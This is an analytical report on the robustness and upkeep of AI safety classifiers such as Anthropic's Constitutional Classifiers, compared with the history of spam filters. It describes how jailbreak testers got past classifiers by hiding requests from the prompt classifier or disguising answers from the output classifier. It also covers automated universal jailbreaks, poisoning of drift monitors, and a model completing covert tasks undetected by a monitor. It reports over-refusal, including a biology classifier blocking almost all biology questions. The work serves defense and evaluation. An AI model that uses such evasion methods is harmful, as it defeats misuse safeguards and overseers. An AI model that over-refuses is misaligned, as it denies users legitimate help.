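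### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

Unlike the 2023 record, Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers include attackers who knew about the classifier and were trying to beat it. The January 2025 version had one classifier that read the prompt and another that read only the answer. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracted answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimates that about 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one. They filed 113 reports, but no reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

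That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to deploy. A later version added 0.38 percentage points to the model's refusal rate and used 23.7% more compute. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, but the best evidence of robustness comes from the human testers, who attacked the prototype and not this version.

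Cunningham and colleagues later had people attack a more practical system with the same two-classifier design. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. A weakness counted as serious if the attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight. One classifier read prompts and the other read answers, but neither read the two together. The successful attacks either hid the request from the first classifier or disguised the answer from the second.

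The team then built three more systems, ending with the version published in January 2026:

| System | What it reads | Serious weaknesses found | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | The prompt alone and the answer alone | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | The answer together with its prompt | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
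| Two-stage exchange classifier | The same, with a small classifier screening for a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | The policy model's activations, then the prompt and answer if the probe is suspicious | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version. None found an attack that got the guarded model to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

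The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four weaknesses, so finding two could easily be luck. But the newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, so an improvement is likely.

The test conditions also changed for the last two systems. The team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes should have made weaknesses easier to find. But the team also stopped deducting queries from a limited credit, which may have encouraged testers to send more queries per serious attempt and so lowered the rate.

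Most of the fall in refusals probably came from recalibration or other changes made before the redesign. Anthropic describes the final version's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but in the direct comparison the two-classifier design already refused only 0.073%. The final version also refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

### New designs and newer base models

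The move to an exchange classifier is the clearest case of a gain from design. The team took the existing prompt classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and let it read the answer as well, with no special training for the new task. The rate of serious weaknesses fell by about half. Only one attack got answers to all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four that did so against the old system. Some of the gain may have come from having a more capable model read the answers, because the old answer classifier was smaller than Haiku. The larger model also explains the 50% rise in compute.

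Newer base models mattered most in the next step. The two-stage system, whose larger classifier was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The new larger classifier and the software improvements that came with it account for a factor of three, and screening with a small classifier first accounts for a factor of 1.8. The rate of weaknesses hardly changed, at 0.0088 per thousand queries compared with 0.0089. The newer model may have made up for attacks that the small first stage let through, but the team didn't test the two changes separately.

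The last step was again mostly a change in design. The text classifier still came from Haiku 4.5, but a linear probe replaced the small first-stage classifier and contributed 55% of the final score. The probe sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, which cut compute by another factor of eight.

The probe may also have made the system more accurate. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier tests, a probe combined with a text classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than two text classifiers combined. The probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes. The team used the same exchanges to choose the weights for the two scores and to test the combination, which made the result look a little better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

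This saving comes with a risk for a developer who keeps retraining the policy model. The final version depends on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike the three text-only systems before it, so changing that model's weights could make this version outdated even if attackers did nothing new.

### How long classifiers lasted in practice

Nobody has published how long a production classifier lasts without updates, because developers step in when they learn of a problem. The Constitutional Classifiers changed often. Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The final version was in a trial on live traffic by December, and the refusal rates for the other systems also come from production traffic. Anthropic therefore seems to have gone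 through four designs in about eight months.

Some of the changes were responses to outside testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes weaknesses that American and British government testers found in its early classifiers. The company stopped one class of attack with a patch, but a universal jailbreak led it to restructure the safeguards instead of blocking only that exploit.

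According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier within days of the model's launch on June 9, 2026. The US government knew of their report by June 12 and imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the model returned on July 1. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

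Three days is a poor estimate of how long the classifier was useful. The bypass gave access to routine defensive work that the classifier blocked as a precaution, and several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was known when Anthropic restored access. Estimates of how long a classifier lasted depend on whether they count to the first bypass of any kind, the first harmful one or the first universal one, and these could be months apart.

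At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier blocked almost all biology questions. By August 7, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules, generated new training data and retrained it. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%. The classifier had been too broad from the start, so the revision isn't evidence that it had gone stale, but it does show that classifiers can need replacing for reasons other than attacks.

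The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a longer series of tests across several companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It compared two systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system, using a publicly known attack, and more than 7 hours in the later one, using a new attack. On February 17, 2026, the month after Anthropic published its final version, AISI announced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could shorten how long a fixed classifier resists jailbreaks, since finding them no longer depends on a few experts.

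AISI also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if its monitor doesn't improve too. For instance, the model may understand a language that the monitor doesn't. A developer who upgrades the policy model and keeps the old classifier may therefore give attackers new options, even if the classifier performs as well as before on old attacks.

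There is less evidence from real misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and reports no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, but some on the company's older model lines. This is mildly encouraging, but the report can include only misuse Anthropic detected, and an attack that got past the classifier would be harder to find afterwards.

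Some failures have nothing to do with the classifier's accuracy, so retraining it would not have fixed them. During the bounty on the first Constitutional Classifiers, a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak. From May 2025 to April 2026, The Next Web reports, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run at all on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

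## What does the contest between spammers and spam filters show?

Spammers have been trying to beat email providers' filters since the 1990s, so spam filtering has a long record that safety classifiers lack. A spam filter that nobody updates gets worse at a rate that depends on which features it uses. The subject of a spam campaign can disappear within a week, while traces of the software that sent it can stay useful for a year or more. This record is a better guide to how people attack a classifier than to how a policy model drifts, because retraining doesn't push a model to get past a classifier unless something in the training rewards it.

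### Six releases of one filter

SpamAssassin is a free spam filter that relies heavily on hand-written rules, such as one that matches deliberate misspellings of "Viagra". Each rule has a score, and the filter marks a message as spam if the scores of the rules it matches total more than a threshold, usually 5. Its developers published 25 versions between 2002 and 2010. Researchers can still run the old ones, so each is in effect a frozen classifier.

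In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six of these releases, dated from October 2002 to June 2009, on the same 2,223,353 spam messages. The messages arrived between 1998 and 2010 at spam traps, addresses set up only to attract spam. The team turned off every rule that depended on outside blacklists, because old copies weren't always available. The study therefore measures only how well each release detected spam from the message itself.

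The team first counted how often messages matched the rules that were new in each release. The average number of matches per message peaked around the year of release and then fell for every release except the last, which had been out for only eight months when the data ended. The decline was slowest for the 2002 release.

The team also identified the best release for each message, meaning the one that matched the most rules, this time counting old rules as well as new ones. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. But old releases never became entirely obsolete. In 2010, the 2009 release was the best for 60% of spam and the 2007 release for more than 15%, and even older releases were the best for most of the rest.

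The number of matching rules is not the same as recall, since a message that matches three rules instead of five may still score above the threshold. The team therefore also recorded whether each release would have caught each message, and an algorithm sorted the messages into four groups with similar results. Weighting the groups by size gives the last column:

| Release | Long-standing spam (41% of messages) | Spam common from about 2004 (36%) | Spam that grew from 2007 (12%) | Mostly early spam (11%) | All spam |
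|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 (2002) | 57% | 7% | 18% | 17% | 30% |
| 2.6.4 (2003) | 79% | 6% | 20% | 15% | 39% |
| 3.0.0 (2004) | 83% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 35% |
| 3.1.0 (2005) | 88% | 22% | 2% | 2% | 44% |
| 3.2.0 (2007) | 98% | 100% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 3.3.0 (2009) | 97% | 99% | 100% | 0% | 87% |

The oldest release caught 57% of the long-standing spam, which dominated until about 2004, so it probably caught about half of all spam when it came out. It did much worse later because more of the spam was of kinds it had never caught well. The same can happen to a safety classifier after the policy model is updated.

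Newer releases weren't better at everything. The 2007 release caught a third of the last group, but the 2009 release caught almost none. The study included no legitimate mail, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from flagging messages more readily.

### Did spammers react to the rules?

Calais Guerra and colleagues attribute the decline in matches to spammers, who stopped using a trick once they noticed that filters had detected it. Some tricks fit this account. Malformed Outlook message identifiers appeared in 23% of spam before a filter release had a rule for them and in 1% afterwards, and subject lines in capital letters fell from 13% to 1%. Other tricks spread after detection. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%, and a sign of mail sent directly from a home computer's address rose from 1% to 7%.

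However, rules can match less spam over time even if no spammer reacts to them. Developers write rules for spam they have already seen, so if spam changes for any reason, a release will fit last year's spam best. Spam that used HTML to break up suspicious words began to decline at the end of 2003, before the 2004 release that introduced rules against it. Other filters may have caught it sooner, though.

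The way the spam was collected may also partly explain the sharp drop for release 3.2.0. Wang, Irani and Pu (2013) used a later copy of the same archive in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*. They report that one spam trap received a flood of messages in 2006, most of them duplicates, and that the archive's owner later disabled the trap. If release 3.2.0 happened to be good at catching those duplicates, the share of spam it caught would have fallen in 2007 even if spammers had changed nothing.

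The history of a single rule is a cleaner test. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows a rule that matched an unusual format in the lines separating the parts of an email. It matched 17% of the developers' spam collection and no legitimate mail. The rule was public in SpamAssassin's source code from May 2004 and went into a full release that September. Its match rate held steady for the first four months and fell slightly after the release, but the rule still caught a good portion of spam in May 2005. The post suggests that many spammers used pirated mailing software that they couldn't update, and that the customers of a large provider such as AOL were a more tempting target than SpamAssassin's users.

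The subject matter of spam changes much faster. According to Microsoft's *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006), a campaign usually lasted about a week. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett (2003) describes a burst of spam in April 2003 that advertised playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men. Few of the words specific to that campaign were still useful for detecting spam a few months later. A filter that relies on such passing subjects will go stale soon after training. Other subjects, such as mortgages and pornography, never went away, so a filter that relies on them may last for years.

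### The case that spam changes slowly

Terry Sullivan argued in 2004 that the volatility of spam was a myth. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, he recorded which SpamAssassin rules 2,500 spam messages matched and condensed the results into two combined measures. The measure that accounted for 70% of the variation between messages hardly changed over time, while the one that did change accounted for only 16%. Juntunen (2004), who had been saving spam since late 2000, told the developers of another filter that spam "changes a lot more slowly than common thought suggests".

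This analysis probably understates the change. Tricks that matched none of SpamAssassin's rules would not have shown up in it, and those are the ones that make a rule-based filter out of date. A small share of the variation can also decide whether a message falls above or below the threshold. Sullivan's data ended in 2004, which may matter too. Wang and colleagues sorted 5.1 million spam messages into ten topics and found that business news was the most common until 2004, after which the leading topic changed 11 times by mid-2013.

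Other evidence suggests that regular updates can keep up with spam. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), a student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness had not changed substantially over two years, as both the filter and spam evolved. This is compatible with the six-release study because the project followed a filter that its developers kept updating.

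Updating a filter doesn't guarantee steady performance. *Latest VBSpam test results show drop in spam catch rates again* (2012) reports that, in Virus Bulletin's tests, commercial filters missed an average of about one spam message in 700 in March 2012 and one in 167 in July. The higher rate is still only 0.6%, but users would have seen about four times as much spam if they had been sent the same amount. McMaster University's *Spam Cycles* tells the university's email users to expect such swings, with more spam arriving as spammers learn what the filter detects and less after each update to its rules.

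### Training a filter on old mail

Modern spam filters learn from examples, so a filter is as old as its training data. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) measured how the age of that data affects error ("ham" is legitimate mail). They used all the mail one person had received over 8 months and another had received over 11, and tested on the most recent month. They first trained a filter on the month just before it, then repeated the training with progressively older months. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so zero means perfect ranking.

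In the first mailbox, the error was 0.02% with fresh training data and five to ten times higher, between 0.1% and 0.2%, with data six or seven months old. In the second, it rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% over roughly ten months, a change well within the margin of error. Both filters still ranked nearly every message correctly. Martins da Cruz and Cormack conclude that a filter can sometimes remain acceptable without recent training data.

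A filter trained on new spam and old legitimate mail wrongly flagged far more legitimate messages than one trained on old mail of both kinds. It had learned to recognise new messages instead of spam, using clues such as dates, server names and daylight-saving offsets. With these clues removed from the first mailbox, training on new legitimate mail and old spam worked almost as well as training on fresh data for both, so changes in legitimate mail had done more damage there than changes in spam. In the second mailbox, neither class was clearly worse to leave old.

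A developer could easily make the same mistake with a safety classifier by adding harmful outputs from a new policy model to a training set whose harmless outputs all came from the old one. The classifier could then learn to tell the two models apart, as an early version of HaloGuard did. Adding harmless outputs from the new model, which are easy to collect, would avoid this.

The same problem complicates a longer study. In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018) trained a separate filter on each year's spam from 2000 to 2016 and tested it on the other years. The accuracy of the 2000 filter fell sharply after 2001 and then levelled off. The filters from 2005, 2010 and 2015 were highly accurate in every year.

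The archive held far fewer messages from 2000, so the filter trained on that year had less to learn from, and its results don't establish that spam changed greatly around 2001 and little after that. The legitimate mail was also the same throughout, about 19,000 messages from the energy company Enron, mostly from around 2000 and 2001. A later filter could score well by learning to tell modern email from Enron's, and the strongest signs of spam did include character encodings that Enron's staff may never have used. The later filters' high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they would have stayed accurate in a real inbox.

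*SpamDam* (2024) reports that filters trained on spam text messages sent up to 2012 or 2015 lost significant recall on spam from 2018 onwards, while filters trained on more recent data lost less.

### When the proportion of spam changes

A filter can also seem to go stale because spam's share of the mail has changed, even if the filter's recall and false-positive rate haven't. Fawcett combined one person's spam with another's legitimate mail from 2002 and found that spam's share ranged from 67% to 99% from week to week. In a third person's mail, it ranged from 32% to 90% from day to day. The amounts of spam and legitimate mail both varied, and there was no reason for them to rise and fall together because the senders were unconnected.

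Suppose a filter catches 95% of spam and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail. If spam makes up 32% of incoming mail on one day and 90% on another, its share of the messages that reach the inbox rises from about 2% to about 31%. The filter's error rates on spam and on legitimate mail are the same on both days, but the user would think it had failed on the second.

Events outside the contest can cause such changes. In the second mailbox that Martins da Cruz and Cormack studied, the volume of spam dropped abruptly in November 2008, when internet providers cut off McColo, a company that hosted spammers' servers. The share of harmful requests could change just as suddenly if a jailbreak becomes popular or a model update blocks one.

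### Filtering as a game

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a spammer who sets out to beat a particular filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a two-player game. The spammer gains something when a message gets through but loses something with each change to it, because changes take effort or make the advertisement less effective. In the paper's experiments, the spammer gained 20 units for getting a message through and lost one for each word added.

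The filter was naive Bayes, a simple method that was then standard. In simplified form, it gives each word a weight and adds the weights up:

score = Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Words more common in spam have positive weights, and words more common in legitimate mail have negative ones. The filter flags a message if its score is above a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than 20 units.

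Suppose the threshold is 0 and a message scores 6. Adding three innocent words with weights of −2.5, −2 and −1.8 lowers the score to −0.3 at a cost of 3, so the spammer adds them. If the message scores 60 instead and no available word has a weight below −2.5, the spammer needs at least 24 words. Adding them costs more than a delivered message is worth, so the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

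A filter that expects this can respond. For each message *x*′ it receives, it works out which original messages the spammer would have changed into *x*′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(*x*′ | spam, after changes) = Σ P(*x* | spam), over every *x* that the spammer would send as *x*′

A message that scores just below the threshold and contains a few unusually innocent words now looks suspicious, because a disguised advertisement would look the same.

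Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. They counted a wrongly blocked message as ten times as bad as a missed spam. The table gives the number of spam messages each filter missed:

| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
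| Adds words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to spam completely defeated the ordinary filter. The other filter missed no more spam than the ordinary one had missed before the attack, and it blocked at most one legitimate message in any of these tests. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter.

The team also trained both filters on the linguistics list and tested them on a different collection of email. The results were only marginally worse than with training on that collection. Deliberate changes of 20 words or fewer hurt the ordinary filter much more than this change of subject and senders did. This is a reason to expect selection pressure to be more dangerous to safety classifiers than accidental drift, although naive Bayes is much easier to fool than a modern language model.

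The prepared filter's success also depends on strong assumptions. The filter was given the spammer's exact penalty for each change, and the spammer acted as if the filter were unprepared. Dalvi and colleagues relaxed the second assumption by repeating the game and having the spammer learn a new model of the filter from its latest decisions in each round. The prepared filter did better than the ordinary one throughout, but the contest never settled when spammers could add words. Once spammers used an innocent word heavily, it became a sign of spam, so they dropped it. The word then appeared less often in spam and became useful to them again, so the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

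Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda ran a similar contest over nine rounds, repeated on 500 random samples of email. When the spammer removed suspicious words, the filter retrained on all the altered spam from earlier rounds did best. A filter retrained only on unaltered spam got gradually worse, even though it had more training data each time.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who write and share jailbreaks work much as spammers do. Spammers have opened accounts with large email providers and sent themselves test messages until one got through. Old tricks persist in both cases because many people keep using whatever they already have. The frozen jailbreak detector's slow decline over 2023 looks much like that of the SpamAssassin rule that still worked a year after it became public.

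A policy model doesn't profit from harmful outputs, so only its training can reward evasion. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for flagged outputs comes closest to the game that Dalvi and colleagues describe. The task reward corresponds to the value of a delivered message, and a KL penalty corresponds to what the spammer loses by changing one. In their game, the amount of spam is fixed and the spammer can only disguise it, but a policy model can also avoid the penalty by stopping the unwanted behaviour, as many models did in the experiments on reward hacking and lying.

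A policy model can also change more abruptly than spam does, because a developer can give every user the new model at once. Spammers switch software at different times, which is one reason old filter releases still caught some spam in 2010. Malware may be a better comparison, because some malware contacts its operators through web addresses that an algorithm generates, and a new algorithm can change all the addresses at once. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that detectors of these addresses deteriorated rapidly within one or two years, even when they were trained on data from as recently as 2023.

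However, the developer of a policy model has a large advantage over an email provider because it usually controls both the model and the classifier. It can run the new model's outputs through the old classifier before release, keep the classifier's verdicts out of training, and return to an earlier checkpoint if the new model evades the classifier. An email provider can't test its filter on next month's spam or stop spammers from learning whether their messages arrived. A business that buys its policy model from one company and its classifier from another has less control than a developer that runs both.

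Email providers can get labels much more easily than developers of safety classifiers can. Spam is often most of the mail they receive, and people who see a missed message are usually annoyed and can report it. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received, and it used the answers to retrain its filters. Harmful outputs are far rarer, and someone who used a jailbreak to get one has no reason to report it. A safety classifier could therefore lose much of its recall before its developer received the kind of warning that an email provider gets every day.

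## When is refreshing a classifier better than leaving it fixed?

A refresh is worthwhile when the harm it prevents outweighs the work of making and checking the update. If a classifier gets worse steadily, there is a best interval between refreshes. If it gets worse suddenly when a new policy model comes out, the developer has to decide at each release whether to refresh it. Either way, repairs that take little work can be frequent, while full retraining should usually wait for evidence that something has gone wrong.

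### The best interval under steady decline

Suppose a frozen classifier's miss rate rises by *a* each week, *n* harmful attempts arrive each week, and each miss costs *c*. A refresh costs *K* and returns the miss rate to its starting level. If the developer refreshes every *T* weeks, the added miss rate climbs from zero to *aT* and averages *aT*/2, so the average weekly cost is:

*K*/*T* + *cnaT*/2

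Waiting longer spreads the cost of the refresh over more weeks but lets more harm through. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*K* / (*cna*))

The 2023 jailbreak record gives a rough value for *a*. The frozen detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in about 39 weeks, or 0.136 percentage points a week. The attempt volume and costs used below are invented. With 10,000 harmful attempts a week and a cost of $10 per miss, each week of delay adds $136 to the weekly cost of misses. If a refresh costs $20,000, the best interval is about 17 weeks, at an average cost of $2,330 a week. If a refresh costs $500, the best interval is under 3 weeks, at an average cost of about $370 a week.

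The interval doesn't have to be exact. Refreshing half as often as the formula recommends, or twice as often, raises the average cost by only 25%. Because the formula takes a square root, misjudging the cost of a miss by a factor of four changes the recommended interval by only a factor of two.

For the worst harms, nobody can estimate the cost of a miss that closely. At $1,000 per miss, the best interval between $20,000 refreshes is less than two weeks, which may be too short to build and test a new version properly. The formula then stops being useful, because the developer can refresh the classifier only as fast as it can validate an update.

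The value of *a* is also uncertain because it comes from one detector that nobody was trying to evade. A refresh may restore only part of the lost recall, as happened when the jailbreak detector was trained on its own labels.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which can justify a refresh even when recall hasn't changed. Anthropic retrained Claude Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 mainly because it was blocking too many harmless questions.

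### When the decline comes with a release

Suppose instead that a new policy model raises the miss rate by *d* on the day it launches, and the next release is *L* weeks away. Leaving the classifier fixed until then costs *cndL*, so refreshing it is better if *cndL* is greater than *K*.

With the same traffic and cost per miss, and 12 weeks between releases, a $20,000 refresh saves more than it costs if the release raised the miss rate by more than 1.7 percentage points. For a $500 refresh, the threshold is 0.04 points. If the $20,000 refresh takes four weeks to build and test, it is in use for only the remaining eight weeks, and the threshold rises to 2.5 points. Developers can avoid this delay by testing the classifier on the new model's outputs before launch.

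Refreshing a classifier on a fixed calendar works badly when losses come suddenly at particular releases of the policy model, because a refresh just before a release may be out of date within days. Testing the classifier at every release and refreshing it only after a serious loss is usually cheaper. Suppose a refresh costs *K* and 2 releases in 20 do enough damage to justify one. Refreshing at every release costs 20*K*, while testing at every release costs 20 tests plus 2*K*, so testing is cheaper if one test costs less than 90% of a refresh. Detectors of AI-written text followed roughly this pattern, with their performance collapsing suddenly at particular model releases.

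The comparison between refreshing a classifier and leaving it fixed undervalues new labels, because labelled examples of a new kind of harm can also train later classifiers. A probe refitted to one version of the policy model, however, may be useful only until that version is replaced.

### Four kinds of refresh, from cheap to expensive

| Refresh | What it requires | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
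|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Stored harmless prompts | A false-positive rate that has moved | Harmful outputs that now score below harmless ones |
| Input correction for a probe | The same unlabelled prompts run through the old and new models | Activations that have moved | Kinds of harm the old probe never detected |
| Correction layer | Hundreds of labelled exchanges | Mistakes that a small probe can recognise from the classifier's activations | Mistakes that those activations don't reveal |
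| Retraining | New labelled examples and a full round of testing | New kinds of harm | Kinds of harm missing from the new examples |

Labels and testing add far more to the cost of refreshing a classifier than computing time does. In the experiment described next, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter classifier took about six minutes on one GPU.

### Correcting a classifier without retraining it

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a correction layer for an off-the-shelf text classifier. The classifier first labels a prompt and its answer safe or unsafe. A linear probe on the classifier's activations then estimates the probability that this label agrees with the deployer's written policy. If the probability is below one half, the system reverses the label.

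The "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate probes because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a shared probe did in all 60 comparisons. Updating the policy model can't change the classifier's activations, which the probes read, for a given text, but it can change what text the classifier receives.

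The layer improved agreement with the policy for three classifiers on two datasets. For Llama Guard 3 on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, agreement rose from 86.4% to 92.6%. The layer caught 70% of the unsafe exchanges that Llama Guard had missed, but the false-positive rate rose from 4.9% to 8.0%. On the other dataset, WildGuardMix, the layer caught 35% of the misses and the false-positive rate fell from 4.1% to 2.6%.

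An LLM judge, GPT-5-Nano, supplied both the labels used for these figures and the labels used to train the layer. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the results against human labels instead, the layer had reduced WildGuard's accuracy on WildGuardMix from 98.7% to 95.7%. A correction layer learns to match its training labels, so a deployer should check those labels before trusting the corrections.

### One hundred simulated repairs

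To test maintenance, Sandoval and Topcu trained the layer without ten categories of harm. They then added one category at a time to ordinary traffic guarded by Llama Guard 3, gradually raising its share to at most 30%. They ran this ten times per category, for 100 episodes of drift.

After an alarm, the procedure refitted the probes with 300 new labels and tested them on another 300. An update passed if, compared with before the drift, its recall was no more than 5 percentage points lower and its false-positive rate was no more than 5 points higher. If it failed, the procedure added another 300 training labels, up to a total of 1,200.

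Updates passed in 79 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt, and Sandoval and Topcu referred the other 21 for fine-tuning. The median number of labels used was 600. At a hypothetical price of $5 per label, those would cost $3,000, and the earlier formula would give an interval of about seven weeks.

Recall rose after the repair in only 44 of the 79 successful episodes, and the median change was 1.4 points. In the other 35, the old probes already met the recall standard, since their recall was at least as high as that of the new ones. The failed episodes had started from a lower median recall, 71% compared with 79% for the successful ones. Using every available label, up to 3,720 per episode, raised the number of successes from 79 to 87. Seven of the 87 needed more than 1,200 training labels, and recall rose in all seven. In the 13 episodes that still failed, the median change in recall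 beyond the first 300 labels was zero.

Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard in one failed episode, with 480 labelled exchanges. Llama Guard's own recall rose from 76% to 83%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 4.7% to 7.5%. Refitting the correction layer on top lowered the false-positive rate to about 3%, with a recall of 79%.

However, the original Llama Guard with a refitted layer also passed on a larger test of 2,820 exchanges, with a recall of 78%. It had failed the smaller test because that test contained only about 50 harmful exchanges, so each miss changed recall by about 2 points. Using too small a test can lead a developer to retrain a classifier unnecessarily.

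A Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on Llama Guard's ordinary scores can raise the alarm without the correction layer. Both this monitor and the layer's own detected all 100 episodes. The Llama Guard monitor was slightly later, detecting the new category when it made up a median of 13.4% of traffic, compared with 11.5% for the layer's monitor. But it raised no false alarms in 90 runs on clean traffic, while the layer's monitor raised 14.

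All the drift was simulated in single English exchanges, and it came from new categories of harm rather than a new policy model. The results support trying a low-effort repair before retraining, but they don't show how often such a repair would work after a model release.

### Retraining only the weakest classifier

*Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues, 2009) compared occasional retraining with constant retraining on spam blogs, which are automatically generated sites that combine copied text with advertisements or links. The researchers trained five classifiers on 1,400 blogs from 2005. Each classifier used a different kind of evidence, such as the words, the outgoing links or the HTML tags. The researchers then classified 1,500 blogs from 2006.

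After every 100 blogs, the researchers measured how often each pair of classifiers agreed, which requires no labels. If a pair's agreement fell below 95% of its original level, they counted the pair as weak. In the most economical version, they retrained only the classifier that appeared in the most weak pairs, using the group's combined verdicts as labels. They also repeated the tests with human labels:

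| Classifiers retrained | Accuracy with the group's labels | Accuracy with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 93% |
| The weakest only | 94.9% (6.8 retrainings) | 95.1% (7 retrainings) |
| All those in weak pairs | 95.0% (17.6) | 95.9% (14.75) |
| All five at every check | 95.1% (65) | 96.4% (65) |

With the group's own labels, about seven retrainings gave nearly all the benefit of 65. With human labels, constant retraining gained a further 1.3 points. Occasional retraining therefore loses little when the labels are poor, but a developer with good labels may benefit from retraining on them more often.

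The 2005 blogs came from a search engine that had already removed some spam, while the 2006 blogs came from an unfiltered source and were generally easier to classify. Some of the difference between the policies may therefore come from the change in source and not carry over to ordinary drift.

Chinavle and colleagues also warn that classifiers can agree with each other and still be wrong. They argue that this is less likely in a larger group of classifiers that use varied evidence, because a spammer rarely changes everything at once. This argument is weaker for a policy model in training, because the LLM judges that Wong and colleagues tested got worse together and could have kept agreeing while they got worse.

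### The case for freezing

A fixed classifier makes measurements comparable over time. Suppose flags fall from 200 to 120 per 100,000 outputs after a release. If the developer changed the classifier at the same time, the fall could come from a safer model or a less sensitive classifier.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results that can't separate the effect of a new model from that of a new monitor. In the LinuxArena test, Mythos 5.1 completed covert tasks without detection in 22% of attempts with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on, against a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8. The earlier Mythos Preview had reached 15% in both settings, but against a monitor based on Opus 4.6. Testing both models against both monitors would separate the two effects.

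A developer can keep results comparable after replacing a classifier by running the old and new ones on the same outputs for one release. This limits the argument for freezing, because comparability doesn't require keeping the old classifier in service for years.

Another reason to freeze the classifier is that outsiders have tested and audited a particular version. A refresh puts some of that evidence in doubt, and the developer has to pay for new tests. If each refresh also has a 5% chance of causing $200,000 of damage, its expected cost rises from $20,000 to $30,000, and the best interval between refreshes rises from 17 weeks to 21. But changing the policy model also puts old test results in doubt, even if the classifier stays the same.

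Testing is also becoming faster. Anthropic built an automated system to attack three generations of its classifiers for biological weapons. On eight questions from its bug bounties, the system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations of question and classifier. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties. Faster testing shortens the work of each refresh, which favours refreshing more often.

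Freezing also keeps bad data out of the classifier, whether it comes from an attacker or from the classifier's own mistakes. The monitor that triggers a refresh can also take in bad data. In Sandoval and Topcu's tests of several attacks in a row, each successful repair added the latest attack to the traffic that the monitor treated as normal. Five sequences reached 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0 repairs before they stopped, two of them because the next attack set off no alarm. In one, attacks already made up 54% of the monitor's "normal" traffic. Without an alarm, nobody collected labels, so nobody could tell whether harm was getting through.

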